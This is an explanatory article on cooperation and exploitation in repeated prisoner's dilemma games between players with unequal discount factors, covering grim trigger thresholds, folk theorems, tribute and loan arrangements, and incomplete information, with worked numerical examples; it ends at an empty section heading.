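# Cooperation and exploitation among agents with different planning horizons in repeated games

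## What is a planning horizon in a repeated game?

In game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, a repeated game is one in which the same players face the same choice repeatedly and can see what happened before. A trader who cheats a regular customer may lose that customer's future business, which is not a risk with a stranger who won't return. How much the trader cares about that loss depends on their planning horizon, which is roughly how much of the future they consider when choosing today. Players can be people, firms, governments or computer programs, and their horizons often differ. A landlord, for example, expects to own the building long after the tenant has moved out. The basic theory starts with the simpler case in which all players give the future the same weight.

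### The game and its payoffs

The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect, and the table gives their payoffs, with the row player's payoff first.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player gets 5 instead of 3 by defecting against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 by defecting against a defector, so defecting is better whatever the other player does. Two players who each maximize their own payoff therefore get 1 each, although they could have had 3. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of this game, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by switching alone. Theorists usually also require that two rounds of mutual cooperation give each player more than one round of exploiting the other and one of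 being exploited (here 6 against 5), so that taking turns cannot beat cooperating.

A single round of a repeated game is called the stage game. To play the repeated game, a player needs a strategy, which specifies an action after every possible history of play, and a way to compare current and future payoffs.

### Counting later rounds

Theorists usually represent a player's planning horizon with a discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a payoff once for each round of delay. A stream of payoffs u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on is worth u₁ + δu₂ + δ²u₃ + … today. With δ = 0.9, receiving 3 in every round forever is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30. This total is hard to compare with the payoffs in the table, so theorists multiply it by (1 − δ) to get the normalised payoff, which here is 3. The quantity 1/(1 − δ) is the effective horizon, roughly the number of rounds that matter to the player.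 It is ten rounds at δ = 0.9, two at δ = 0.5, and one for a myopic player, whose δ is 0.

The same δ can describe a player who does not discount but is unsure how long the game will last. Suppose that after every round the game continues with probability δ and otherwise stops. The first round happens for certain, the second with probability δ, and the third with probability δ², so the expected total payoff is u₁ + δu₂ + δ²u₃ + …, which is the discounted sum. The expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − δ). If a player both discounts and faces an uncertain ending, the effective δ is the discount factor times the continuation probability.

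Experimenters depend on this equivalence because they cannot give a participant a discount factor, but they can have a computer end the game at random. In *Infinitely Repeated Games in the Laboratory*, Fréchette and Yuksel (2016) set the continuation probability at 0.75, which gives four rounds on average, and compared this with other ways of producing the same δ. The methods are theoretically equivalent for players who care only about expected payoff, but people behaved a little differently under them, so δ summarises incentives slightly better than behaviour. When the experimenters shrank the payoffs over four guaranteed rounds and then began ending the game at random, the expected length rose to seven rounds and more participants defected throughout.

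The minmax payoff is the lowest payoff that the other players can force on a player who responds as well as possible. In the prisoner's dilemma, the harshest thing an opponent can do is defect, and the best reply is to defect too, so each player's minmax payoff is 1.

### When cooperation can last

Consider a strategy that game theorists call grim trigger: cooperate until the other side defects once, then defect for ever. If both players use it and neither departs from it, each gets a normalised payoff of 3. A player who defects gets 5 once and 1 in every round after that, for a normalised payoff of (1 − δ)·5 + δ·1. Cooperating is at least as good when

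3 ≥ (1 − δ)·5 + δ·1,

which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2. Put another way, defecting gains 2 today and costs 2 in every later round, and those later rounds are worth enough only if the effective horizon is at least two rounds. The threat is also believable. Once both players defect for ever, neither gains by stopping alone, so carrying out the punishment is in each player's interest. Strategies that remain best replies after every possible history, including histories that never come about, form a subgame-perfect equilibrium. When discount factors differ, each player has to clear its own threshold, as Maor (2010), in *Cooperation under Incomplete Information on the Discount Factors*, sets out.

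People often defect even in repeated games where cooperation can be an equilibrium. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled data from 15 papers, in which 2,415 participants each played several repeated games against changing partners. By the seventh game, about 14% of participants cooperated in the opening round when cooperation could not be an equilibrium, and about 49% did when it could.

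Part of the reason is that a cooperator has to worry about meeting a defector. If a player thinks the partner is equally likely to play grim trigger or to always defect, then with the payoffs above, cooperating is the better choice only if δ is at least 0.6. Between 0.5 and 0.6, cooperation is an equilibrium, but a cautious player will avoid it. In the pooled data, the opening cooperation rate was about 56% in games that met this stricter condition, called risk dominance, and 16% in games that did not. Even among games that met it, cooperation rates were high only where δ was well above the threshold. At δ = 0.9, for example, a player with these payoffs does better by cooperating even if the chance that the partner is playing grim trigger is only 1 in 17.

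### The folk theorem

Joint cooperation is one of many arrangements that patient players can sustain. Game theorists knew this long before anyone published a proof, hence the name "folk theorem". The version with discounting comes from *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986). It applies to any pair of average payoffs that the players could produce by some mixture of the stage game's outcomes and that gives each of them more than their minmax payoff. If the players share a discount factor close enough to 1, some subgame-perfect equilibrium yields exactly that pair. The two-player proof uses a temporary punishment. After any departure from the agreed path, the players minmax each other for a fixed number of rounds and then return to the path. If either player deviates during the punishment, it starts again. With three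 or more players, the result needs an extra condition, which makes it possible to reward those who carry out a punishment.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the folk theorem allows average payoffs of 3 each from mutual cooperation and 2.5 each from taking turns defecting. It also allows a lopsided arrangement in which both players cooperate in 40% of rounds and only the second cooperates in the other 60%. The first player then averages 4.2 and the second 1.2, which the second accepts because mutual defection would give only 1. The theorem does not favour fair arrangements over lopsided ones, and permanent mutual defection remains an equilibrium at any δ.

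### A last round that everyone knows

The result is different if the players know when the game will end. Suppose it lasts exactly ten rounds. No rounds follow round ten, so the players treat it as a one-shot game and defect. In round nine, both know they will defect in round ten whatever happens now, so neither can be rewarded or punished later, and they defect again. This reasoning, called backward induction, applies to round eight and so on back to round one. Always defecting is therefore the only subgame-perfect equilibrium for any known number of rounds, however patient the players are.

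The argument requires each player to be certain that the other is rational, certain that the other is certain of this, and so on. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry, each must also expect the other to defect on the next move even after a long run of mutual cooperation. A small doubt on any of these points can make cooperation sensible for most of a long game. Salmi (2024) shows that partners can also keep cooperating when each knows a latest possible end date but they do not share that knowledge, even if the situation is arbitrarily close to one in which the end is common knowledge.

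In laboratory experiments, play seems to move toward the textbook answer of defecting in every round. *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) reanalyses five earlier experiments and adds a new one. It finds that people learn to cooperate up to some round and defect from then on, and that this round moves earlier as they gain experience. This shift can be very slow, though, and simulations based on how participants learned suggest that some cooperation would survive long experience when the payoffs favour it.

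Cooperation can also fail in an endless game if the players come to value the future too little. Benoît and Krishna (1996), in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, give an example in which the discount factor δ starts near 1 and falls towards 1/2. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a player who defects on a cooperator gets 5 and the cooperator gets −3. Cooperation requires a δ of at least 0.6, so it must fail late in the game, and from that point it unravels backwards as it does in a game with a fixed end. If the payoff for defecting on a cooperator is 4 instead of 5, the threshold falls to 1/2, δ always stays above it, and the folk theorem holds again.

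### Five meanings of "horizon"

People use the word "horizon" for at least five different things, and a player can have plenty of one and little of another.

The discount factor measures patience by setting how much value a payoff loses by coming later. A firm that will run out of cash next month is impatient even if it expects to be trading with the same supplier in ten years.

A known end date is a feature of the game, not of any player's preferences. Two contractors on a three-year project that neither can extend may have no reason to protect their relationship in the final week, even if both are very patient.

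Lookahead depth is the number of future moves a player works through before choosing. In *Limited Foresight May Force Cooperation* (Jehiel, 2001), each player forecasts only a set number of coming rounds and also discounts future payoffs, so depth and patience are separate parameters. A player who looks three rounds ahead may care a lot about round fifty but be unable to foresee how today's choice will affect it.

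The timescale of learning is how quickly a player changes its strategy in response to results. In the study by Embrey and colleagues, participants adjusted their strategies over many complete games, while a single defection had consequences within a round or two. A planner can in principle look ahead over both timescales, predicting what the other player will do next and what it will have learned to do by next month. A naive learner adjusts to current payoffs without predicting either.

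An agent's length of stay is how long it remains in the game. *Repeated Games with Long-run and Short-run Players* (Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin, 1990) studies a long-run player who faces opponents who care only about the present. A restaurant in a tourist district is in this position, because a tourist's best choice depends only on tonight's meal. The game can continue after an agent leaves, since others can take its place and may know what happened before they arrived.

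Memory length, which gets confused with all of these horizons, is the number of past rounds on which a player can condition its choice. A player who remembers only the last round can carry out grim trigger by cooperating if both sides cooperated in that round and defecting otherwise. With δ = 0.99, that player has a memory of one round and an effective horizon of a hundred. A myopic player will defect in the prisoner's dilemma even if it remembers a thousand rounds perfectly. *Limited horizon forecast in repeated alternate games* (Jehiel, 1995) proves that when players take turns to move and forecast a limited number of rounds, their memory capacity has no effect on which solutions exist.

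### Exploitation

A player exploits its partner when it raises its own payoff by holding the partner below what mutual cooperation would give them. For example, a player who averages 4.2 while the partner averages 1.2 is exploiting the partner. Two players stuck in mutual defection are both badly off, but neither is exploiting the other.

The more patient player comes out ahead in some games, but not in all. In the prisoner's dilemma, a myopic player always defects, whatever its opponent does, so a patient opponent can do no better than defect too and receive a payoff of 1.

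The lopsided arrangement is a worse problem for the slogan. Suppose a public random draw decides in each round whether both players cooperate (probability 0.4) or only the exploited one does (0.6), and any departure leads to defection forever. The exploited player is most tempted in a round of joint cooperation, when defecting gains 2 at once. It would then lose only 0.2 per round, because it would get 1 instead of an average of 1.2, so it will keep to the arrangement only if 0.2δ ≥ 2(1 − δ), or δ ≥ 10/11. The exploiter is also tempted by a gain of 2 but would lose 3.2 per round, so a δ of about 0.38 is enough. The arrangement therefore requires more patience from the exploited player than from the exploiter. If the exploited player's δ were below 10/11, it would take the 5 in a round of joint cooperation and end the arrangement.

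"Winning" is also ambiguous when two players discount the future differently. Agranov, Kim and Yariv (2023), in *Coordination with Differential Time Preferences*, paired participants in a game where matching choices pay 6 to one player and 1 to the other, and mismatched choices pay nothing. In one version, one player had a 90% chance of staying in after each round and the other had a 30% chance. Most pairs found an intertemporal trade, in which the impatient player took the 6 for the first two or three rounds and the patient player took it from then on. With a switch after two rounds, the patient player's expected total is about 50 and the impatient player's is about 8, mostly because the patient player expects to play ten rounds and the other fewer than two. Divided by the expected number of rounds, these totals are about 5.1 for the patient player and 5.6 for the impatient one, both higher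 than the 3.5 per round from an even split.

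## Does cooperation survive when one side is less patient?

Suppose the patient player in the prisoner's dilemma has a discount factor of 0.9, the impatient player has one of 0.4, and both players know this. The payoffs are still 5, 3, 1 and 0.

### Each player has its own threshold

Under grim trigger, each player weighs its own gain from defecting against its own later loss, so the other player's discount factor doesn't affect the comparison. Cooperating forever is worth 3 to either player. Defecting is worth 0.1·5 + 0.9·1 = 1.4 to the patient player and 0.6·5 + 0.4·1 = 3.4 to the impatient one, so the impatient player defects in the first round. The patient player can predict this, and because cooperating against a defector yields 0 instead of 1, it defects too. Both end up with 1.

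By Maor's general formula, a player's threshold discount factor is (T − R)/(T − P), where T is the payoff for defecting on a cooperator, R the payoff for mutual cooperation and P the payoff for mutual defection. Here it is 1/2 for both players. If one player falls below the threshold, the other's extra patience can't make up for it, even with a discount factor of 0.999.

Permanent defection already holds the impatient player to its minmax payoff, so no other punishment would be more effective, and no strategy can keep these two players cooperating in every round.

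Cooperation also depends on the less patient side in *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines* (2025), which models two companies competing for places in the results of a search engine built on a language model. Each company can leave the ranking alone or attack it to push its own product up. Suppose an attack works half the time and costs 5% of the market's value, and the market falls to 40% of its normal value if both companies' attacks succeed. The model's formula then gives a threshold discount factor of about 0.62. If an attack costs 10%, the threshold falls to about 0.46, and a company with a discount factor of 0.5 would switch from attacking to holding back. Making defection more expensive is therefore one way to get an impatient player to cooperate without changing its patience.

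### Paying the impatient player to stay

Cooperation can also survive if the patient player gives something up. Suppose both cooperate in the first round, and in the second only the patient player cooperates, as a kind of tribute to the impatient one. They repeat this pair of rounds forever, and if either departs from the plan, both defect from then on.

Starting from a round of mutual cooperation, the impatient player gets 3, 5, 3, 5 and so on, for a normalised payoff of (3 + 0.4·5)/(1 + 0.4), or about 3.57. The patient player gets 3, 0, 3, 0 and so on, for a normalised payoff of 3/(1 + 0.9), or about 1.58. The table compares each player's payoffs from keeping to the plan and from departing from it, counted from the round in which it chooses.

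| Round | Player | Keeps to the plan | Departs from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | Impatient | 3.57 | 3.40 |
| Both cooperate | Patient | 1.58 | 1.40 |
| Tribute | Impatient | 4.43 | 2.20 |
| Tribute | Patient | 1.42 | 1.00 |

In a tribute round, the impatient player could depart from the plan only by cooperating, which would earn 3 instead of 5 and trigger the punishment. The patient player could depart by defecting, which would earn 1 in that round and 1 in every later round. The threat of punishment is believable for the same reason as in plain grim trigger. The plan repeats every two rounds, so these four comparisons cover the whole game.

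The plan works because it gives the impatient player more of the reward soon, when it is discounted less. Under plain grim trigger, a player who defects gains 2 today and loses 2 in each later round, and at a discount factor of 0.4 those losses are worth only 1.33 today. With the tribute, the losses alternate between 4 and 2, starting with 4 in the next round, and are worth about 2.29, which is more than the gain of 2.

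*Equilibrium Restoration in a Class of Tolerant Strategies* (Balanquit, 2011) describes a version of this arrangement called a tolerant trigger strategy. Alternating tributes allow one player to be less patient but require the other to be more patient. In Balanquit's example, the payoff for defecting on a cooperator is 4 instead of 5, so the ordinary discount factor threshold is 1/3. The tributes lower the impatient player's threshold to about 0.26, but the patient player then needs a discount factor of at least 0.77. With a payoff of 5, the impatient player's threshold falls from 0.5 to about 0.37 and the patient player's rises from 0.5 to about 0.84.

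The tribute must also recur indefinitely. Balanquit proves that a fixed number of tribute rounds followed by permanent cooperation cannot be an equilibrium, since after the last tribute the impatient player faces the original choice and defects. A fixed number of cooperative rounds followed by permanent tribute also fails, because the patient player won't start an endless run of tributes.

The patient player won't give two tribute rounds for every round of mutual cooperation. Its payoffs would be 0, 0, 3, repeating. Counted from the first 0, that is worth less than the 1 per round it could get from mutual defection, at any discount factor below 1. The patient player can offer fewer tributes to someone who is only slightly too impatient. By Balanquit's formula, an impatient player with a discount factor of 0.45 will accept two rounds of mutual cooperation per tribute, and one at 0.49 will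 accept four.

If both players had a discount factor of 0.4, they couldn't schedule even one round of mutual cooperation. Each would need at least 4 per round afterwards to make up for not defecting, for a total of 8, but the game pays them at most 6 per round combined. This is an example of a point noted in *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (2026), that unequal discounting can support cooperation which equal discounting can't.

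### Is the patient player being exploited?

This arrangement is exploitation by the definition used so far, because the impatient player gets more than the 3 it would have had from mutual cooperation by holding the patient player well below 3. But permanent mutual cooperation was never available to this pair. Mutual defection was, and the patient player gets about 0.58 more than it would have from that, so it has good reason to continue.

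In this game, the patient player can do better than under the tribute, without making the impatient player worse off, if they take turns defecting on each other and the impatient one goes first. The impatient player then gets 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, worth 5/1.4 or about 3.57, the same as under the tribute. The patient player gets 0, 5, 0, 5 and so on, worth about 2.37 instead of 1.58. The impatient player is most tempted to break the arrangement when it is its turn to cooperate. Defecting then would give it 1 in every round from then on, but cooperating and waiting one round for the next 5 is worth about 1.43, so it cooperates.

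Taking turns can fail where a tribute could keep an impatient player cooperating. With Balanquit's payoff of 4, taking turns requires a discount factor of at least 1/3, the same as ordinary cooperation, so it doesn't help when a player is too impatient for that. Letting the impatient player go first is also a simple trade across time, and *Repeated Games with Differential Time Preferences* (Lehrer and Pauzner, 1999) shows that such trades can benefit both sides.

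Fong and Surti (2009), in *The optimal degree of cooperation in the repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, allow the players to make side payments. When the discount factors are far enough apart, the equilibria that neither player could improve on without hurting the other have only partial cooperation, and the impatient player repeatedly pays the patient one. For example, suppose the patient player always cooperates and the impatient one always defects, then pays the patient player 1.6 at the end of each round. The impatient player keeps 3.4. If it refused to pay, it would save 1.6 once but lose 2.4 in every later round, because both players would then defect. At a discount factor of 0.4, those later losses are worth exactly 1.6, so it gains nothing by refusing. The patient player gets 1.6, which is more than the 1 it would get from mutual defection but well below the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation.

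In all of these arrangements, the impatient player does well because its threat to defect is credible. Either player could threaten to defect unless it gets a tribute, but the patient player would be bluffing, since defecting would bring it 1.4 instead of 3. The impatient player would get 3.4 by defecting, so it would carry out the threat.

Levine, Modica and colleagues (2015), in *Evolution of Impatience*, describe impatience as a commitment device of this kind. In their model, a sheriff demands part of a farmer's output and threatens to destroy some of the rest if the farmer refuses. The punishment would come one period after the payment, so the farmer pays only if the demand is no larger than the farmer's discount factor times the threatened damage. If the threatened damage is 100, a farmer with a discount factor of 0.9 pays up to 90, and one with a discount factor of 0.4 pays up to 40.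 A sheriff who knows this demands less from the impatient farmer. Impatient farmers also invest less in their crops, which puts them at a disadvantage, but for some parameter values the model has a stable long-run population in which some farmers are impatient.

This advantage disappears when the player is too impatient. In the prisoner's dilemma here, cooperating lowers a player's payoff by at least 1 today and can raise it by at most 4 in each later round. Below a discount factor of 0.2, no promised future gain makes up for the immediate loss, so the player always defects and both sides get 1. In bargaining over how to divide a sum, the patient side usually has the advantage.

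Levine and colleagues also point out that the commitment has to be public. In their model, the sheriff observes the farmer's discount factor before making a demand. A player who can't tell whether an opponent is patient or impatient has no particular reason to offer better terms.

### When neither knows how patient the other is

Real partners seldom know each other's discount factors. Maor and Solan study a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each player knows its own discount factor and has only beliefs about the other's. Each player either plays grim trigger or always defects, and its choice can depend on its discount factor and beliefs. Players learn each other's choice in the first round, so a player using grim trigger risks being exploited only in that round.

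Let p be the probability a player gives to the other playing grim trigger. If it cooperates, its normalised payoff is 3 when the other cooperates and δ when the other defects (0 in the first round and 1 afterwards). If it defects, it gets 5 − 4δ against a cooperator and 1 against a defector. Cooperating is at least as good when

p ≥ (1 − δ)/(3δ − 1).

This gives the earlier figures of an even chance at δ = 0.6 and 1 in 17 at 0.9, while a player at 0.5 has to be certain of the other's cooperation. The required chance falls with patience because a patient player has much more to gain from a good partnership than it loses in one bad round. (Maor and Solan use the payoff of 4, for which the cut-off is (1 − δ)/(2δ).)

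Their main theorem gives necessary and sufficient conditions for an equilibrium of this type. A player who cooperates must have a discount factor at or above its own threshold and must believe the other will cooperate with probability at least equal to the cut-off. A player who defects must believe that probability is at most the cut-off, because otherwise it would prefer to cooperate.

In one of their examples, with the numbers changed to fit the payoffs used here, each player's discount factor is equally likely to be 0.4, 0.6 or 0.9, independently of the other's. In one equilibrium, players at 0.6 and 0.9 cooperate. A player at 0.6 then expects cooperation with probability 2/3, which is above the 1/2 it needs to cooperate. In another equilibrium, only players at 0.9 cooperate. A player at 0.6 then expects cooperation with probability 1/3 and does not cooperate, but 1/3 is still enough for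 a player at 0.9. Players are equally patient in both cases, and those at 0.6 cooperate if they expect others at 0.6 to do so.

### Beliefs about beliefs

The probability p is the chance that the other player will cooperate, which is not the same as the chance that the other player is patient. Even a patient player will defect if it thinks its partner is likely to defect. Each player therefore has to consider what the other believes about it, what the other thinks it believes, and so on.

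Maor and Solan give an extreme example of this. The most patient players are sure they face the least patient, the least patient are sure they face the most patient, and players in the middle are sure they face someone like themselves. Only the players in the middle cooperate. The most patient players would be the best partners in the population, but they defect because they expect the other player to defect.

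In a less artificial and more worrying example, each player believes the other's discount factor is within 0.001 of its own, with every value in that range equally likely. Players below 0.6 then defect, even when both are comfortably above 0.5. A player at exactly 0.5 needs to be certain of cooperation, but it thinks there is an even chance that the other is below 0.5 and will defect, so it defects. A player slightly above 0.5 might now meet one of these new defectors, so it defects too. The same reasoning continues upwards until 0.6, where an even chance of cooperation is enough.

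Two players at 0.55 will therefore defect under these strategies. Each is certain that the other is above 0.5, certain that the other is certain of it, and so on for about fifty steps, but cooperation fails because the chain eventually reaches someone who wouldn't cooperate. A smaller margin of error lengthens the chain but doesn't save cooperation. Maor and Solan prove that, with their payoffs, the threshold rises in this way from 1/3 to 1/2. The threshold of 0.6 in the version here is also the risk-dominance threshold, because a player on the borderline thinks that the other is as likely to be below it as above it.

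Accurate private estimates are thus not enough. Maor and Solan show that cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma comes close to what full knowledge would allow if, in most situations, both players are nearly sure of the true discount factors, nearly sure that the other is nearly sure, and so on indefinitely. Their result is for approximate equilibria, in which a player might gain a very small amount by deviating. A landlord and tenant who sign a ten-year lease in each other's presence have something like this shared near-certainty, which they would lack if each had only made a good private guess about the other's plans.

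### Who cooperates first?

The unravelling depends on both players having to commit at the same time. Players can sometimes do better by using the first round to reveal how patient they are. Suppose one player is known to have a discount factor of 0.6, and the other's is either 0.6 or, more likely, 0.2. The first player doubts the other's patience too much to open with cooperation. It can instead defect in round one, while the other cooperates if its discount factor is 0.6 and defects if it is 0.2. If the first player sees cooperation, both play grim trigger from round two.

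The signal works only if an impatient player wouldn't fake it. A faker loses 1 in round one (getting 0 instead of 1) and gains 4 in round two by defecting on a partner who has started to trust it, so faking is worthwhile for any player with a discount factor above 1/4. A player with a discount factor of 0.2 wouldn't fake the signal, but one at 0.4 would, which makes the signal useless.

Cooperation is harder to start when neither player knows whether the other is patient, because each would like the other to go first. *Signaling and tacit collusion in an infinitely repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Harrington and Zhao, 2012) studies a game in which each player is either patient enough to cooperate or completely myopic, and only the player itself knows which. Its example is two petrol stations on the same street, each of which might raise its price in the hope that the other follows. A patient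 player who cooperates first takes a loss that round but shows that it is patient, so cooperation can begin if the other player is patient too. Waiting avoids the loss but may delay cooperation.

In the equilibria that Harrington and Zhao examine, patient players who haven't yet cooperated do so in each round with some probability, so each round of mutual defection makes a player think the other is less likely to be patient. If a player starts out thinking there is an even chance that the other is patient, and patient players cooperate 30% of the time, one round of mutual defection lowers that estimate to about 41%. The probability that cooperation starts in the next round keeps falling towards zero but never reaches it. Two patient players may therefore never manage to cooperate, though neither ever gives up completely.

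The same game can also have equilibria in which patient players immediately reveal that they are patient, and players do better in these. Harrington and Zhao set them aside because they wanted to explain the delays people see in experiments and markets.

The option to build trust gradually sometimes leaves two sides with less in total than a plain choice between trusting fully and not trusting at all, even though theorists have often recommended starting with a small stake, which seems to limit what the first mover can lose. Kartal, Müller and Tremewan (2021) show this in *Building trust*, both in theory and in the laboratory, for a game of indefinite length where one side doesn't know how trustworthy the other is. Trustworthiness in this game need not mean patience.

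## Can unequal patience benefit both sides, and who gains more?

A patient player sometimes has to give something up to keep an impatient partner cooperating. Unequal patience can also leave both players better off than equal patience would allow, because they can trade early gains for later ones. Lehrer and Pauzner worked out how far these trades can go in two-player games and why players can't sustain many of them.

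### Where the extra value comes from

In Agranov, Kim and Yariv's matching game, two players who always match share 7 points per round, 6 for one and 1 for the other. If they have the same discount factor, each round counts for the same fraction of both players' normalised payoffs, so those payoffs can't add up to more than 7, whoever gets the 6 in each round. Likewise, in any repeated game with equal discounting, every sequence of play gives the players a weighted average of the stage game's payoffs, so their total can't exceed the highest total available in a single round.

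With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.3, a round counts for different fractions of the two payoffs.

| Round | Fraction of the impatient player's payoff | Fraction of the patient player's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.063 | 0.081 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.073 |

The total is highest if each round's 6 goes to the player for whom that round counts more, so the best schedule is the switch after two rounds mentioned earlier. It gives the impatient player a normalised payoff of 0.91·6 + 0.09·1, or about 5.55, and the patient player 0.19·1 + 0.81·6 = 5.05. Together they get 10.6 instead of 7. If they took turns, with the impatient player getting the 6 first, they would get about 4.85 and 3.37, so both prefer the early switch.

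Kochov and Song (2020), in *Repeated Games with Endogenous Discounting*, describe such a trade as a loan, in which the impatient player borrows from the patient one and repays later. Repayment doesn't require threats in this game. When the patient player's turn comes, the impatient player gets 1 by matching and 0 by refusing, so if both expect the schedule to continue, neither gains by departing from it alone.

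### Loans that the borrower won't repay

Suppose a prisoner's dilemma pays 5 for defecting alone, 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating alone. The impatient player has a discount factor of 0.95 and the patient player has one of 0.9999. If only the patient player cooperates for the first 100 rounds and only the impatient player cooperates after that, their normalised payoffs are about 4.97 for the impatient player and 4.95 for the patient one. Both are far above the 3 from mutual cooperation, because the first 100 rounds carry more than 99% of the weight in the impatient player's payoff but only about 1% in the patient player's. However, the impatient player is in effect a borrower, and it has a reason to default when its turn to cooperate comes.

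Once the 100 good rounds are over, though, the impatient player gets 0 in every remaining round if it repays the loan. If it defects, it gets at least 1 in each round, however the patient player punishes it. The impatient player will therefore default, and the patient player, foreseeing this, won't make the loan. Raising the impatient player's discount factor doesn't help, since 1 in every round is better than 0 in every round at any discount factor.

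The general condition is that each player's remaining payoff must be at least its minmax payoff at every point in the plan, and not only at the start. If a plan pays a player uₜ in round t, then for every round τ

(1 − δ)(u_τ + δu_{τ+1} + δ²u_{τ+2} + …) ≥ that player's minmax payoff.

Theorists call this sequential individual rationality. Lehrer and Pauzner showed that in two-player games, as both discount factors approach 1, the payoffs achievable in subgame-perfect equilibrium approach those of the plans that meet this condition.

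In the theorem, both players become more patient while their relative patience stays fixed. This is like the same two people meeting every day instead of every month. Each loses less value between meetings, so both discount factors rise, but one still discounts a year's delay twice as heavily as the other. A trade that took three years of monthly meetings now takes many more rounds but the same three years, and it still ends with the impatient player receiving less than its minmax payoff. This is why many trades fail however patient the players become.

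The patient player can make the deal enforceable by asking for less. From round 101, it could accept the lopsided arrangement described earlier, in which both players cooperate in 40% of rounds and only the impatient one cooperates in the rest. The impatient player then averages 1.2 per round, which is enough for it to keep to the deal at its discount factor of 0.95. Over the whole game, the impatient player's payoff is about 4.98 and the patient player's is about 4.16. Only the patient player gives up payoff to make the plan enforceable, because it is the one whose rewards come later. Neither player is exploited over the game as a whole, although one defects on the other in most short stretches of play.

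The gains are much smaller when the players are similar. With discount factors of 0.98 and 0.99, they could favour the impatient player for 15 rounds, cooperate for the next 65, and then switch to the same lopsided arrangement in the patient player's favour. This gives the impatient player about 3.17 and the patient player about 3.12, slightly more than steady cooperation would.

Kochov and Song compare their results with the economist Frank Ramsey's conjecture that the most patient people in a competitive economy would eventually own all the capital. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the most efficient plan would likewise eventually give the patient player everything, but the impatient player can stop cooperating.

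Their own model has identical players whose patience depends on how well they are doing. If players grow less patient as they do better, taking turns defecting can be more efficient than steady cooperation, and nearly all efficient plans drift towards an equal division, so the minmax condition stops mattering. If players grow more patient as they do better, whoever is ahead becomes more patient than the other, and efficient plans then favour that player further, eventually pushing the other below its minmax payoff. Steady mutual cooperation is then the only fully efficient outcome they can sustain.

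### What players can reach and what they can sustain

If contracts were enforceable, the impatient player could bind itself to repay. *Repeated Games Without Public Randomization* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2019) therefore distinguishes the payoffs players could reach if they kept to a plan from those they can sustain when either may break it.

For suitable discount factors, players can achieve any combination of payoffs in which each player's lies strictly between its lowest and highest in the stage game. In the prisoner's dilemma used here, both players could get 4.9, even though their combined payoff in any single round is at most 6. In a three-player game, all three could come close to their best outcome at once.

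Fewer payoffs are sustainable, and their limits depend on which player is less patient. In this prisoner's dilemma, under Dasgupta and Ghosh's conditions, the impatient player's payoff is capped at 5 and the patient player's at about 4.33. Both players can come close to their caps at once if each is patient enough and their patience differs enough. They can't both get more than about 4.33, whatever their discount factors.

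The argument for the lower ceiling takes any plan that meets the minmax condition and recalculates both players' payoffs with the patient player's discount factor. This gives later rounds more weight in the impatient player's payoff. Because that player's payoff from any round onward was already at least 1, its recalculated payoff is also at least 1. With the same discount factor for both players, the two payoffs must be a weighted average of the stage game's payoffs. The best average for the patient player that still gives the impatient one at least 1 has both cooperating a third of the time and only the impatient player cooperating otherwise, which gives the patient player 4.33. This limit doesn't apply to the impatient player's actual payoff, because that payoff comes mostly from the early rounds.

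The same ordering appears with more players. In one of Dasgupta and Ghosh's examples, three players each choose between two actions. If exactly one of them picks the "right" action, that player gets 2 and the others lose 0.5 each. Otherwise, all three get 0. The highest sustainable payoffs are 2 for the least patient player, 1.5 for the next and 1 for the most patient. Payoffs of 1.9, 1.4 and 0.9 are possible in equilibrium, but only if the least patient player gets 1.9 and the most patient gets 0.9. These payoffs add up to 4.2, although the group never earns more than 1 in a single round.

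These are upper limits, and the players may settle well below them, for example on steady mutual cooperation.

Lehrer and Pauzner's plans use a public random draw, such as a coin toss, though they thought that players could do without it. Salonen and Vartiainen (2008), in *Valuating payoff streams under unequal discount factors*, show that players sometimes need it. Their players allocate one indivisible prize in each round. Suppose the discount factors are 0.5 and 0.9, and the impatient player is to get a normalised payoff of exactly 0.5. It can win only the first prize, which leaves the patient player 0.9, or every prize except the first, which leaves the patient player 0.1. No other sequence gives the impatient player 0.5. With a public random draw, the patient player could get any expected payoff between 0.1 and 0.9. Dasgupta and Ghosh show that sufficiently patient players don't need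 the draw to sustain ordinary mixtures of outcomes that give each player more than its minmax payoff, provided that the stage game's payoffs don't all lie on one line, as they do in the prize example.

Fujishige and Chen (2013) show that a longer game generally lets players reach more payoffs, since they have more flexibility about when to trade.

With three or more players, the group must be able to reward those who carry out a punishment without also rewarding the offender, which is impossible if two players want exactly the same things. Chen and Takahashi (2012), in *A folk theorem for repeated games with unequal discounting*, prove a version of the folk theorem for any number of players, provided that no two of them rank all possible sequences of play in the same way. Unequal patience can satisfy this condition. Suppose two players always receive identical payoffs, and the group can give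 them each 10 now or 12 next round. A player with a discount factor of 0.9 prefers to wait, since the 12 is worth 10.8 to it today, while a player with a discount factor of 0.5 prefers the 10. The group can therefore favor one player over the other by choosing when to pay them.

All these results assume that players can see what the others did. But firms in a cartel may see only sales figures, which depend partly on luck. *Characterizing the limit set of perfect and public equilibrium payoffs* (Sugaya, 2015) extends the folk theorem to players who see only a noisy public signal. The signal has to help them tell which of any two players is more likely to have broken the agreement, and whether players are carrying out the punishments they are supposed to. Theorists already required these conditions for equally patient players, so differences in patience don't make cheating harder to detect.

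### Do people find these trades?

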